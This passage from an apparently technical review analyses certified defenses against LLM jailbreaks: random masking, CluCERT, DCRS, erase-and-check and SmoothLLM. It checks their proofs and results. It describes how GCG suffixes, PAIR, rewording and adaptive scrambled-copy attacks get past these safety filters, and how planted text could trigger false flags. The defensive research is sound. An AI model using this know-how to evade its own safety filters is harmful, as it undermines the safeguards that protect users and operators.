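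The table compares the maximum number of edits the proof can certify with the median sizes Cheng and colleagues report. It also gives accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, as a measure of how useful the model remains.

| Share of tokens visible | Most edits the proof can certify | Median size reported | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
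| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 68.3% |

Even the printed condition is not enough to explain all of these figures. With 70% of the input visible, 100,000 unanimous votes would satisfy it for at most seven edits, fewer than the reported median of 8 and average of 14.6.

In the corrected column, protection against six edits halves the model's MMLU accuracy, and the settings that preserve accuracy certify nothing. Cheng and colleagues also list insertions and deletions among the attacker's options, but the certificate would cover only replacements because their proof compares the two texts position by position.

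The test results don't depend on the theorem. With 70% of the prompt visible, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and fine-tuning on partly hidden prompts may well be the reason. But this result gives only an upper bound on robustness.

### CluCERT

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies classification and arithmetic answers from ChatGPT-3.5 against replaced words. It first asks a language model to trim the input to its most important words, a step RanMASK also used. It then swaps random words in the trimmed text for synonyms, discards the copies whose meaning has drifted, and counts the votes among the rest. Each input takes 1,000 copies, and the failure probability is 5%. The table gives the average certified size in words.

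| Test | RanMASK | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| News topics (AG News) | 2.78 | 3.51 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.80 | 1.16 |

The improvement over RanMASK is modest, and three steps in CluCERT weaken the argument for it.

The certified size is the number of changes allowed in the trimmed text, not in the original text that an attacker edits. Editing one word of the original could change which words the model keeps, and so may cause several changes to the trimmed text. RanMASK's figures in the table have the same problem.

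CluCERT's replacements also let an edit affect the copies, because each is a synonym of the word it replaces, whereas RanMASK uses the same mask symbol for every word. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "careless", the swapped copies may say "negligent" where they would have said "considerate". The copies of the original and edited text then differ even when the defense has swapped the word at the edited position, so the overlap count no longer applies.

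The third step, the filter, discards copies that have drifted in meaning, which can remove many of the dissenting votes. If 70 of 100 copies vote "positive" and the filter discards the other 30, the positive share rises from 70% to 100%, although the base model hasn't changed. The overlap formula limits how far the vote can shift over all the random copies, but a shift of the same size is a larger fraction of the vote among the copies that remain. The attacker's edit may also change which copies the filter keeps.

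Wang and colleagues multiply the allowed shift in the vote by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how well the synonyms preserve meaning. A γ below 1 enlarges the certificate but relies on an assumption about the model, because when the vote is nearly unanimous, a model that reacts to one trigger word can shift it by the full amount in the formula. So unlike the guarantees for ablation and masking, this one doesn't hold for every base model against every edit in the stated set.

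In the CluCERT paper's own comparison, the method reduces accuracy only slightly. With Vicuna, an open model, it classified 91.0% of unattacked film reviews correctly, compared with 84.2% for RanMASK. TextBugger, an attack that changes words and characters, still succeeded on 41.3% of the reviews. Wang and colleagues estimate that generating the 1,000 copies takes about a seventh as long as self-denoising, because looking up synonyms is faster than using a language model to fill the gaps.

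### Counting tokens and measuring how far they move

All the certificates described so far treat every replacement as equally severe, so swapping "big" for "large" counts the same as swapping it for a trigger word. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) introduces DCRS, which counts the replaced tokens and also measures how far each replacement moves the token's embedding, the list of numbers with which the model represents it. DCRS keeps a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. To handle suffixes, it pads the prompt with dummy tokens, so that an added suffix replaces padding and the length stays the same.

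In the 100-word example, hiding alone can't certify four edits when 20 words are visible, because about 60% of the copies show at least one. Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings can help if each edit moves an embedding by no more than σ, the standard deviation of the noise. The four edits together then move the input by at most 2σ, and at that distance an attacker can change at most 68% of the votes in the copies that show an edit. The total loss is at most 0.60 × 0.68, or about 41 percentage points, so a vote share above 91% is enough to certify the prediction.

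The noise helps against edits that stay close in embedding space. But an attacker who writes an adversarial suffix can choose any token in the vocabulary. When replacements move much farther than σ, the noise adds almost no protection, and the certificate depends almost entirely on how many tokens were edited. A small movement in embedding space also doesn't guarantee that the meaning is the same, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings.

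### Meaning and the token budget

"Semantic" means something different in nearly all of these methods. In SAFER, a semantic replacement is one on a list of synonyms, and that list defines the attacker's options. Cheng and colleagues use "semantic tokens" for the part of the prompt that the user writes, as opposed to the fixed template, so their "certified semantic smoothing" involves no judgment about meaning. CluCERT takes synonyms from WordNet, a database of related words, and from word embeddings, and uses a second language model to score whether each of the defender's copies still resembles the original. Those scores determine which copies count, but the attacker may replace any word with any other.

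The table compares the language-model certificates that report a size.

| Method | What the attacker may replace | What stays fixed | Average size reported | Runs per input | Supported by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, whole prompt | Any token | Length | 2.02 tokens | 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, suffix | Tokens after the first 10, including padding | First 10 tokens, length | 6.41 tokens | 1,000,000 | Yes |
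| Cheng and colleagues, 70% visible | Any token the user wrote | System prompt, template, length | 14.6 tokens | 100,000 | No, zero |
| Wang and colleagues | Any word in the trimmed text | Trimmed length | 1.16 to 3.51 words | 1,000 | Not for every base model |

A GCG-style attack adds about 20 tokens, three times the largest size in the table that is backed by a proof. A majority vote could certify 20 edits in a text of 100 tokens only if the defender left at most three tokens visible, and three random tokens rarely reveal what a request is about. The case of 20 edits and three visible tokens is the 50.8% case from the first table with the two numbers swapped, which doesn't change ρ.

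Redundant text is easier to protect. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times, the average certified size for masking at β = 0.25 rose from 1.44 to 6.84 tokens, since at least one copy of the key words usually survived the masking. Real users don't repeat their requests like this, and a short request may depend on two or three words.

Even with a perfect detector, a token budget is a poor fit for harmful requests, because the number of edited tokens doesn't track the change in meaning. Replacing a few words can make a harmful request harmless, while adding 20 meaningless tokens leaves it just as harmful but exceeds the certified budget several times over. A jailbreak that rewords the whole request may match the original at almost no token positions, which would also put it outside the budget.

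A defender concerned only with added text can use a different budget. Erase-and-check treats a suffix as one block it can delete, instead of counting each token as a separate edit.

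## Erase-and-check for harmful prompts

Many attacks on language models leave a harmful request intact and add tokens to it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed erase-and-check for this case. The method needs a safety filter, a classifier that labels a prompt harmful or safe. Against a suffix attack, it works as follows.

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
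2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the rest. Then do the same with the last two tokens deleted, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of these versions, and safe if it flagged none.

### The certificate

If an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request P, one of the versions that erase-and-check produces is P itself, with the suffix removed. If the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt. The defender doesn't need to know where the suffix starts, because the procedure tries every suffix length up to d.

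This argument holds regardless of how the filter classifies the other versions. Kumar and colleagues attacked one of their filters with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which repeatedly swaps single tokens of a suffix, using gradients to pick promising replacements. A twelve-token suffix was enough to make the filter miss every harmful prompt in the test. Erase-and-check with the same filter still catches all of them, because it also runs the filter on a version without the suffix.

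The filter may be random, as a language model's answers often are. The chance that erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt is then at least the chance that the filter flags P in a single run. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, this gives

detection rate of erase-and-check on P + suffix ≥ detection rate of the filter on P.

A tester can therefore measure the certified detection rate by running the filter on unaltered requests. The rate does not depend on d, which only sets the maximum suffix length the guarantee covers.

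The same argument works for other additions if the defense deletes other sets of tokens. It deletes each block of up to d consecutive tokens in turn to cover one block inserted anywhere, and each combination of up to d tokens to cover tokens scattered through the prompt. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters its tokens, but included this mode in case one appears.

### One flag or a majority

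The certificates for random masking rely on a vote. Kumar and colleagues show that a vote over the erased versions would be much weaker than their rule, which labels a prompt harmful if even one version is flagged.

With d = 20 there are 21 versions to check. If the suffix has 11 tokens, 11 of these versions still contain part of it, and in the worst case the filter passes them all and the majority vote fails. A majority vote therefore can't certify a suffix longer than d/2, or 10 tokens here. Even 10 is optimistic, because the filter would have to flag all 11 versions with the suffix fully erased, including one that is also missing the last ten tokens of the request itself. The harmful requests in the tests average about 16 tokens, and few would still be recognizable after losing ten.

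Image classifiers can't use the one-flag rule, because an attacker may want to push an image from any class into any other. Kumar and colleagues argue that a safety filter only has to resist attacks that make harmful prompts look harmless, since users have no reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful. This is true of prompts that users type themselves, but a model may also read web pages or emails that someone else wrote, and someone who wants to block a task could plant a sentence there that makes the filter flag one version.

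### Results on short prompts

Kumar and colleagues built two filters. The first is Llama 2, an open language model, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful" and to choose "not harmful" if a request is unclear or too short. Any reply that doesn't contain "not harmful" counts as a flag. The second is DistilBERT, a small text classifier, which they trained on 400 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 safe prompts written by ChatGPT. They also trained it on shortened versions of the safe prompts, labeled "safe", so that it would not flag them as harmful.

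The Llama 2 filter flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 of those held out of its training. These are also the certified detection rates. By comparison, Kumar and colleagues cite a result in which a 20-token suffix cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to 16%.

A filter that flags everything would have a certified detection rate of 100%, so the rate means little without knowing what share of safe prompts pass. With d = 20 in suffix mode, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of 520 safe prompts and the DistilBERT version passed 98% of 120. The DistilBERT version was up to 20 times faster and also did well in the two harder modes, as the table shows.

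| What the defense deletes | Largest deletion | Safe prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 10 tokens | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| One block anywhere | 30 tokens | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Scattered tokens | 2 tokens | 100% | 0.32 |
| Scattered tokens | 4 tokens | 100% | 4.59 |
| Scattered tokens | 6 tokens | 99.2% | 28.11 |

Kumar and colleagues tested the Llama 2 version only up to blocks of 12 tokens and up to three scattered tokens, because it quickly became slower and less accurate as those numbers grew.

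The test sets are small. A filter that catches only 97.5% of harmful requests would still catch all 120 about once in 20 tries. The harmful requests used to train and test DistilBERT came from the same list, and the safe prompts all came from ChatGPT, so the filter may have partly learned to tell the two sources apart by style.

All of the prompts are also short. They have between 8 and 33 tokens, and the safe ones average about 14 as DistilBERT counts them. A 14-token prompt contains 95 blocks of up to 10 tokens and only 105 blocks of any length, which explains why raising the largest deletion from 10 to 30 tokens added almost no time. The good results with deletions of up to 30 tokens are therefore not evidence about prompts of several hundred tokens, where the defense would have to check thousands of versions.

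### How the checks and false alarms grow

The table gives the number of filter runs for a 100-token prompt, including any tokens the attacker added. The last column gives the chance of a false alarm on a safe prompt if each run wrongly flags a version 0.1% of the time and the errors are independent.

| Additions covered | Filter runs | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 | 2% |
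| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,811 | 84% |
| Up to 3 scattered tokens | 166,751 | nearly 100% |

Covering six scattered tokens would take about 1.27 billion runs, and covering two separate blocks of up to 20 tokens would take over a million.

The independence assumption is only illustrative. The versions of a prompt are near copies of each other, so a filter that passes one will usually pass the next, and the real false alarm rate should be lower. DistilBERT's results on short prompts fit this, but the defender can't count on a lower rate for long prompts. To keep false alarms at 1% over 1,811 independent runs, the filter could make only about one error per 180,000 runs.

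Some false alarms would occur even with a perfect filter. "How do I shoot my sister's wedding in low light?" is harmless, but deleting the last few words leaves "How do I shoot my sister". A filter should flag that fragment, and erase-and-check then blocks the whole question. Deleting tokens in the middle creates more such cases, since "Tell me how not to poison my dog" becomes a harmful request when one word is removed. Requiring more than one flag would prevent many of these errors, but recognizing P alone would no longer be enough for the guarantee.

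### Faster variants without the proof

Kumar and colleagues also propose three variants that run the filter on fewer versions of the prompt. They tested these variants with DistilBERT on suffixes of up to 20 tokens (d = 20) that GCG had optimized against the filter.

RandEC checks the prompt and a random sample of the erased versions. When it sampled 30% of the versions, it detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. The sample includes the original request P 30% of the time, so the guaranteed detection rate falls from 100% to 30% on requests the filter recognizes. The measured rate is higher because the filter also flags some versions close to P, such as P with a few tokens missing. If about six of the 20 erased versions trigger the filter, a random six will include at least one of them 92% of the time. An attacker who found a suffix that left P as the only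 flagged version would get through 70% of the time, and could resubmit the prompt after a failure.

GreedyEC deletes one token at a time, choosing the one whose removal most increases the filter's score for "harmful". After nine rounds it detected over 94% of the attacked prompts in under 0.06 seconds, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the safe ones. Nine rounds remove only nine tokens, so against a 20-token suffix its success depends on the filter recognizing a harmful request with at least 11 adversarial tokens still attached. The attacker also influences the scores GreedyEC uses to choose which tokens to delete.

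GradEC replaces the search over deletions with gradient descent. It gives every token a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights to make the filter output "harmful", and rounds them to decide which tokens to keep. It detected 76% after 100 steps. Like a PGD attack, this search can fail to find a solution that exists, which lets a harmful prompt through.

These suffixes are a weak test of the variants because GCG optimized them against the filter alone. An adaptive attack on a whole variant could lower any of the three detection rates.

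### Additions and rewording

The certificate holds only if the attacker leaves the request P intact. If the attacker changes one word of P, deleting tokens can't bring the old word back, so no erased version equals P. The altered request is effectively a new P, and the guarantee covers it only if the filter flags the new wording. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that change the request to future work.

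The guarantee is also stated in tokens, while most attackers submit text. If a request ends in "house" and the suffix begins with "hold", the tokenizer may turn "household" into a single token, and deleting that token also removes the end of the request. Kumar and colleagues allow for insertions that split a token of the request, because their filter reads the remaining tokens as text, but the proof assumes that the tokens of P survive next to the added ones. A defender could close this gap in suffix mode by deleting characters instead of tokens, but this would take several times as many checks.

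Even for a pure suffix, the certificate covers only attacks of up to d tokens. An attacker who knows that d is 20 can append 21 tokens, and the certificate no longer applies. In suffix mode, the defender can cover a suffix of any length by checking every possible cut, which takes only 100 checks for a 100-token prompt. With the 0.1% error rate, though, this raises the chance of a false alarm on a safe prompt from 2% to nearly 10%. If a user pastes in a 10,000-token document, the defense has to run the filter 10,000 times, and the document passes only if the filter classifies every opening stretch as harmless.

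Deleting the end of a jailbreak that wraps a request in a story can't reduce it to the bare request. Consistent with this, *Breaking the Assumptions* found that erasing more of the prompt didn't change the success rate of fluent jailbreaks.

### What the filter has to recognize

The remaining premise is that the filter flags the bare request. The Llama 2 filter missed 8% of AdvBench, and for those requests the guarantee is empty or, because the filter's answers vary, weak. The 92% detection rate is also an average over one list, and an attacker can look for a wording that the filter misses. If each new wording had an independent 8% chance of being missed, ten attempts would give a 57% chance of finding one. The attacker could then add any suffix that also gets past the filter and makes the model comply.

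Erase-and-check gives a weaker kind of guarantee than a certified radius, which covers even the worst change within it. Erase-and-check covers every addition to a request, but the attacker chooses the request, and the filter's accuracy on the worst request can be lower than its average accuracy.

An independent test suggests how much the filter matters. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (*JailbreakBench*, 2024) ran erase-and-check with d = 20 and used Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe content, as the filter. For 100 harmful requests, they reused attacks that had worked on the undefended models.

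| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix, no defense | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| GCG suffix, erase-and-check | 17% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Template and random search, no defense | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |
| Template and random search, erase-and-check | 24% | 25% | 8% | 10% |

The second attack combines a handwritten prompt template with a suffix found by random search, so deleting tokens from the end generally doesn't isolate the request. For GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the certificate caps the attack's success rate at the filter's miss rate on the bare requests. The 17% that remained on Vicuna therefore probably comes mostly from requests that Llama Guard didn't recognize as harmful. The same filter missed 61% of the harmful cases when Chao and colleagues tested it as a judge of prompts and responses, which is a related but different task.

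Chao and colleagues called erase-and-check the most solid of the defenses they compared, but they did not adapt the attacks to it, so the success rates in the table are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. They also ran the defended models on 100 harmless requests, each on the same topic as a harmful one, and found that refusals did not rise substantially. This is a harder test for false alarms than ChatGPT's list of safe prompts, though these requests are short too.

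Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove something about the filter itself. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the list of numbers that each one computes for a text just before its final decision. They then drew boxes around the numbers for 10,000 toxic texts and asked whether the classifier flags every point in a box. The final decision depends only on a weighted sum of these numbers, so the lowest possible score in a box can be calculated exactly:

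lowest score = Σ min( wᵢ·lᵢ, wᵢ·uᵢ ) + b,

where wᵢ are the weights, lᵢ and uᵢ are the sides of the box, and b is a constant. In every setup they tried, for all three classifiers, the boxes contained points that the classifier would pass as harmless.

Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes, but they can't convert them back into text, and some may not correspond to any text. A box also includes combinations of values that no toxic text in the sample had. The result therefore doesn't prove that a toxic text gets past the filter. Even a successful proof of this type wouldn't have completed the certificate for erase-and-check, because a harmful request with unusual wording may fall outside the boxes. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts held back for testing.

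### Later defenses against added text

*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) looks for a suffix in the incoming prompt and either removes it or raises a warning before the model reads the prompt. This avoids running a filter on many versions of the prompt, but the defense has to find the suffix correctly, whereas erase-and-check only needs the right cut to be among those it tries. An attacker can design a suffix that the detector doesn't recognize.

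The full erase-and-check procedure has a certified guarantee, so Cheng and colleagues are wrong to call it "merely empirical", although that description fits the three faster variants. With 21 runs of a filter, the full procedure detects any harmful request that the filter recognizes, even when an attacker has added a suffix of up to 20 tokens. Unlike the guarantee for their random masking, this one doesn't cover replaced tokens.

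## SmoothLLM and guarantees that assume how attacks behave

Erase-and-check finds a harmful request by deleting the text an attacker added to it, whereas SmoothLLM tries to garble that text. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) designed SmoothLLM after noticing that the suffixes GCG produces often stop working after a few random typos. Its certificate holds only if enough typos always stop the attack.

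### Scrambled copies and a vote

SmoothLLM works as follows.

1. Make N copies of the prompt, usually no more than 20.
2. In each copy, change a random share q of the characters.
3. Run the language model on every copy, and let a judge label each reply as jailbroken or not.
4. If more than half of the replies are jailbroken, return one of those at random. Otherwise return one of the others.

The changes can replace characters at scattered positions with random ones (swaps), replace a run of consecutive characters (patches), or insert new characters. They can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it begins.

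In the last step, the defense may return a reply that it has just labeled as jailbroken. This is because the judge for GCG attacks used a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counted any reply without one of them as a jailbreak. Ten replies to a question about cooking would all be labeled as jailbroken, and the user should still get one of them.

### Results against optimized suffixes

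On AdvBench requests, GCG suffixes succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM cut both rates below 1%. Even with two copies at q = 10%, the rates were only 13.9% for Vicuna and 3.1% for Llama 2. With two copies, an attack succeeds only if both are jailbroken, because a tie counts as safe.

Robey and colleagues tried 30 combinations of q and N for their main comparison of attacks and reported the best result, which favors the defense. They also tested fixed settings (N = 10, q = 5%) on the requests in JailbreakBench. The table gives attack success rates in percent. In the PAIR attack, a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose until the target complies. The perplexity filter rejects prompts to which a language model assigns too low a probability.

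| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58 | 34 |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1 | 1 |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 |
| PAIR | None | 82 | 76 |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81 | 15 |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47 | 12 |

The filter stopped GCG as well as SmoothLLM did, without running the model ten times. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, but nearly half of those attacks still worked on Vicuna. These models are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The 2024 preprint claimed state-of-the-art results against four attacks, but the abstract of the journal version (Robey et al., 2025) claims only "improved robustness".

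### Model runs and answer quality

Ten copies take ten runs of the model, plus the judge's work. The waiting time grows much more slowly than the number of copies, because a processor can run them together. On an A100, Vicuna took 3.7 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. GCG takes about 256,000 queries and 90 minutes on the same processor to make one suffix.

The larger drawback is lower answer quality, because the user gets an answer to a scrambled question. The table shows accuracy in percent with q = 5% and 20 copies. PIQA tests physical common sense with two choices per question, and OpenBookQA tests science knowledge with four.

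| Test | Model | Undefended | Swaps | Patches | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Llama 2 | 76.7 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 50 |
| PIQA | Vicuna | 77.4 | 66.1 | 71.9 | 50 |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 2 | 33.8 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 25 |
| OpenBookQA | Vicuna | 33.1 | 23.2 | 25.8 | 25 |

On OpenBookQA, the undefended models scored only eight or nine points better than guessing, and at this setting the defense removed nearly all of that margin, although Robey and colleagues describe the scores with and without the defense as "particularly close". Patches reduce accuracy less than swaps but also protect less. With patches, two copies and q = 10%, GCG still succeeded against Vicuna 39.8% of the time.

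They also propose a variant that answers the original, unscrambled prompt when the vote comes out safe. The vote counts as a jailbreak only if all N replies are jailbroken. As printed, this rule would undo the defense, because an attacked prompt whose copies mostly draw refusals would go to the model unscrambled. The reported GCG success rates of 0% to 2% can't come from that rule. The paper probably reverses the two outcomes by mistake, and the model actually answers the original prompt only if no copy draws a refusal. That would explain why the variant matched the undefended model on a test of instruction following.

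### k-instability and the formula

The certificate covers an attack that appends a suffix S to a request G. Robey and colleagues call S k-unstable if, among suffixes of the same length, the jailbreak fails for every suffix that differs from S in at least k positions and succeeds for every suffix that differs in fewer than k.

Let the prompt have m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and let the defense swap M = q·m of them. The number X of swapped characters that fall in the suffix follows the hypergeometric distribution, the same one that gives the number of red balls in a handful drawn from an urn. If the suffix is k-unstable, a copy is disrupted when X is at least k. The chance of this is

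α = Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed over i from k to M.

C(m_S, i) counts the ways to choose i positions in the suffix, C(m − m_S, M − i) counts the ways to place the other swaps in the request, and C(m, M) counts all the ways to place M swaps. (If the suffix is shorter than M, the sum stops at m_S.) The full formula also allows for a random replacement that matches the original character, which occurs 1% of the time with the paper's alphabet of 100 characters.

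The copies are independent, so the vote works like N tosses of a coin that lands on "disrupted" with probability α. The defense succeeds if at least half of the copies are disrupted:

defense success = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

The original paper prints C(M, i) where the first formula needs C(m_S, i). In the example below, this error gives an α of less than one in a million instead of 0.86.

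The definition also has two gaps. It keeps the request fixed, but the defense alters the request too, and the proof doesn't account for those changes. These changes probably weaken most attacks, although a misspelling can sometimes hide a forbidden word from the model. More seriously, if GCG finds two working suffixes of equal length for one request, and they differ in at least k positions, neither is k-unstable, because changing one into the other leaves a working attack. Few real suffixes are likely to meet the definition as written.

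### An example with ten copies

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) illustrates the certificate with a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix. At q = 10% the defense swaps 24 characters, on average ten of them in the suffix. The table gives the results for ten copies without the 1% correction. The last column applies the stricter rule, under which a single refusal stops the attack.

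| k | Chance α that a copy is disrupted | Success with a majority vote | Success if one refusal is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.978 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 8 | 0.863 | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 0.582 | 80% | 99.98% |
| 12 | 0.255 | 8% | 95% |
| 14 | 0.064 | 0.02% | 49% |
| 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With k = 8, the defense succeeds 86% of the time with one copy and 99.9% of the time with a vote over ten. An attacker who can resubmit the prompt would still have a 57% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, since each attempt has a 0.08% chance.

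The guarantee gets much weaker once k exceeds ten, the average number of swaps in the suffix. The vote then favors the attacker, so adding copies makes the defense less likely to succeed. With k = 12, the defense succeeds 45% of the time with two copies and only 8% with ten. Swapping 15% of the characters would raise α to about 0.9 and restore the guarantee for k = 12, but it would further reduce answer quality.

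With k = 25, no copy can have enough swaps, because the defense makes only 24. Both success columns are then zero for any number of copies, and the certificate gives no guarantee. The defense might still stop such an attack if fewer changes sometimes disrupt it, but the formula gives no reason to expect this.

Robey and colleagues computed the formula for k = 2, 5 and 8, but their results suggest that many suffixes were harder to disrupt. Their Vicuna prompts averaged 179 characters, 106 of them in the suffix. If every suffix had been 8-unstable, two copies at q = 10% would have left an attack success rate of about 1%, but the measured rate was 13.9%. Some of the difference may come from the judge. When scrambling made a prompt unreadable, the model sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and the phrase list counted that reply as a jailbreak.

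### Measuring how fast attacks fail

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption directly. They generated GCG and PAIR attacks for 500 harmful requests, aimed them at the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and measured how often the jailbreak survived k changed characters. The success rate fell quickly over the first few changes and then leveled off above zero. They fit the curve

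success rate = a · e^(−b·k) + c.

The reasoning is that only some characters are critical to an attack. If each change has a chance p of altering a critical character, the probability that none of the k changes does so is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. The constant c is the share of attacks that survive any number of changes.

The table gives the two fitted curves the paper prints, both for GCG on Llama 2.

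| Type of change | Fitted curve | Success after 10 changes | Changes needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013 | 2.0% | 6 |
| Patches | 0.165 · e^(−0.112k) + 0.043 | 9.7% | 28 |

The paper attributes the second curve to patches, but the figure it cites is captioned as showing swaps. The figure reference is probably the mistake, because the paper generally finds that patches disrupt attacks more slowly and let more of them succeed, which fits its description of the curve.

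Neither curve reaches zero, so Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace k-instability with a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, among the defense's random copies with at least k changed suffix characters, at most a share ε are still jailbroken. This closes both gaps in the original definition, because it counts only the copies the defense actually makes, including the changes to the request. The bound becomes

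α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(X ≥ k).

In the example with k = 8, an ε of 0.05 lowers α from 0.863 to 0.820 and the guaranteed success from 99.9% to 99.6%. The original assumption ignores the attacks that survive, which makes the guarantee too high, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra call the assumption "overly conservative".

Their second, tighter bound also counts copies with fewer than k changes, using the fitted curve to estimate how many of those are disrupted. The result therefore depends more heavily on the fit.

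They give the example of an organization that wants a success rate of at least 95% and accepts an ε of 0.05. The curve for swaps gives k = 6, and they report that ten copies are typically enough, though by the formula even two copies give 99.5%.

The estimate of ε is the weak point, because the condition describes one suffix but the fitted curve is an average over many. After six swaps, the curve gives an attack success rate of 4.4%. If 22 of the 500 suffixes survived every time and the other 478 never did, the average would be exactly 4.4%, and with ten copies the formula would give a 99.998% chance of stopping an attack. The defense would actually stop the 478, or 95.6% of the attacks, and none of the 22. An attacker could find those 22 by scrambling each suffix a few times on a copy of Llama 2, which is public, and keeping the ones that still work.

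The average also includes suffixes that never worked. The fitted curve for swaps starts at about 31% with no changes, so about 14% of the suffixes that do work survive six swaps. The fitted curve for patches starts at about 21%, but the two curves should start at the same value, so the fits are rough at small k.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that the fitted values may not carry over to other models or attacks and need recalibrating for each. They found that PAIR attacks fail more slowly than GCG suffixes as more characters are changed, and that more of them still succeed, so a defender would have to accept a larger k or a larger ε. They also assume the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the defense's random copies, so their ε applies to attacks designed for an undefended model.

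### A property of the model or of the attack

Cohen and colleagues' image certificate and the SmoothLLM formula both use a vote over random copies of the input, but they rely on different information. The image certificate uses the vote share pA, which the defender measures from the model's behavior around that input.

In SmoothLLM's certificate, k describes how fragile the attack suffix is, and the attacker chooses that suffix after learning how the defense works. The defender can't measure k before the suffix is written. When a prompt arrives, the defender doesn't know which part of it is the suffix, and could only estimate k by running the model on many altered versions. SmoothLLM therefore doesn't certify the individual prompts it receives. Its formula gives the rate at which it would stop attacks if they had the assumed k.

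Every certificate restricts the attacker. Gaussian smoothing assumes a change shorter than R, and the Shadow Attack got around it by making a longer one. That limit applies to the input, so anyone can check it by measuring the distance between two images. The k-instability assumption instead limits how the model responds to the attack, which a robustness guarantee is supposed to establish. The formula assumes that garbling a copy of the prompt stops the jailbreak, and the rest is a binomial calculation.

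A simple attack can violate the assumption. Suppose the attacker adds a paragraph of plain English giving a plausible reason for the request, and the model complies because of that reason. Ten random swaps in the paragraph leave a few typos that the model can easily read through. The model complies with all ten copies, and the vote returns a harmful answer.

Without the assumption, a majority vote at q = 10% cannot certify robustness to even one edited character, because any character the attacker writes remains in at least 90% of the copies.

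The formula is still useful for choosing settings, which is why Robey and colleagues introduce it. For example, it shows that a defender who expects suffixes with k = 8 gains little from using more than ten copies. But Robey and colleagues call k-instability a simplifying assumption, and it is a mistake to read 99.9% as the chance of stopping whatever an attacker sends.

### The case for relying on fragility

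Defenders can reply that both papers measured the fragility of GCG suffixes on hundreds of examples. The defense cut GCG's success rate to about 1%, which gives real protection to an operator who mainly faces people copying published suffixes.

But GCG, the search that produced these suffixes, only looks for a string that works on the exact prompt. A string that fails after one typo scores as well as one that still works after twenty, so we would expect the suffixes to be fragile. Their fragility is little evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who scores each candidate on scrambled copies, which is the EoT approach that broke the randomized purifiers.

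The designers also argue that character noise hinders gradient attacks such as GCG. Changing characters alters how the text splits into tokens, so two copies of one suffix may have different numbers of tokens, and the attacker can't average their gradients position by position. The vote also has no gradient. Robey and colleagues conclude that GCG can't attack SmoothLLM directly.

They built a substitute for the defense that changes random tokens of the suffix instead of characters, which keeps every copy the same length. GCG then optimizes the average loss over those copies. The resulting suffixes were no stronger against the real defense than ordinary GCG suffixes.

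That test provides some evidence, but it resembles the tests that purifiers' designers ran, which often failed because the attack was poorly matched to the defense. Replacing a token does different damage from changing a character, which can split one token into several. The real defense also scrambles the request, which the substitute leaves unchanged.

An attacker can also avoid the gradient obstacle by running the model on character-scrambled copies of each candidate suffix and keeping the candidate with the best average, which requires no gradients. This takes many more runs per candidate, but the attacker only has to do it once for each suffix and can use a public model. Robey and colleagues point out that the attack already takes far more computation than the defense, so a further increase might deter some people. The increase doesn't affect PAIR, which works from the model's replies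 and was designed to succeed in about twenty queries.

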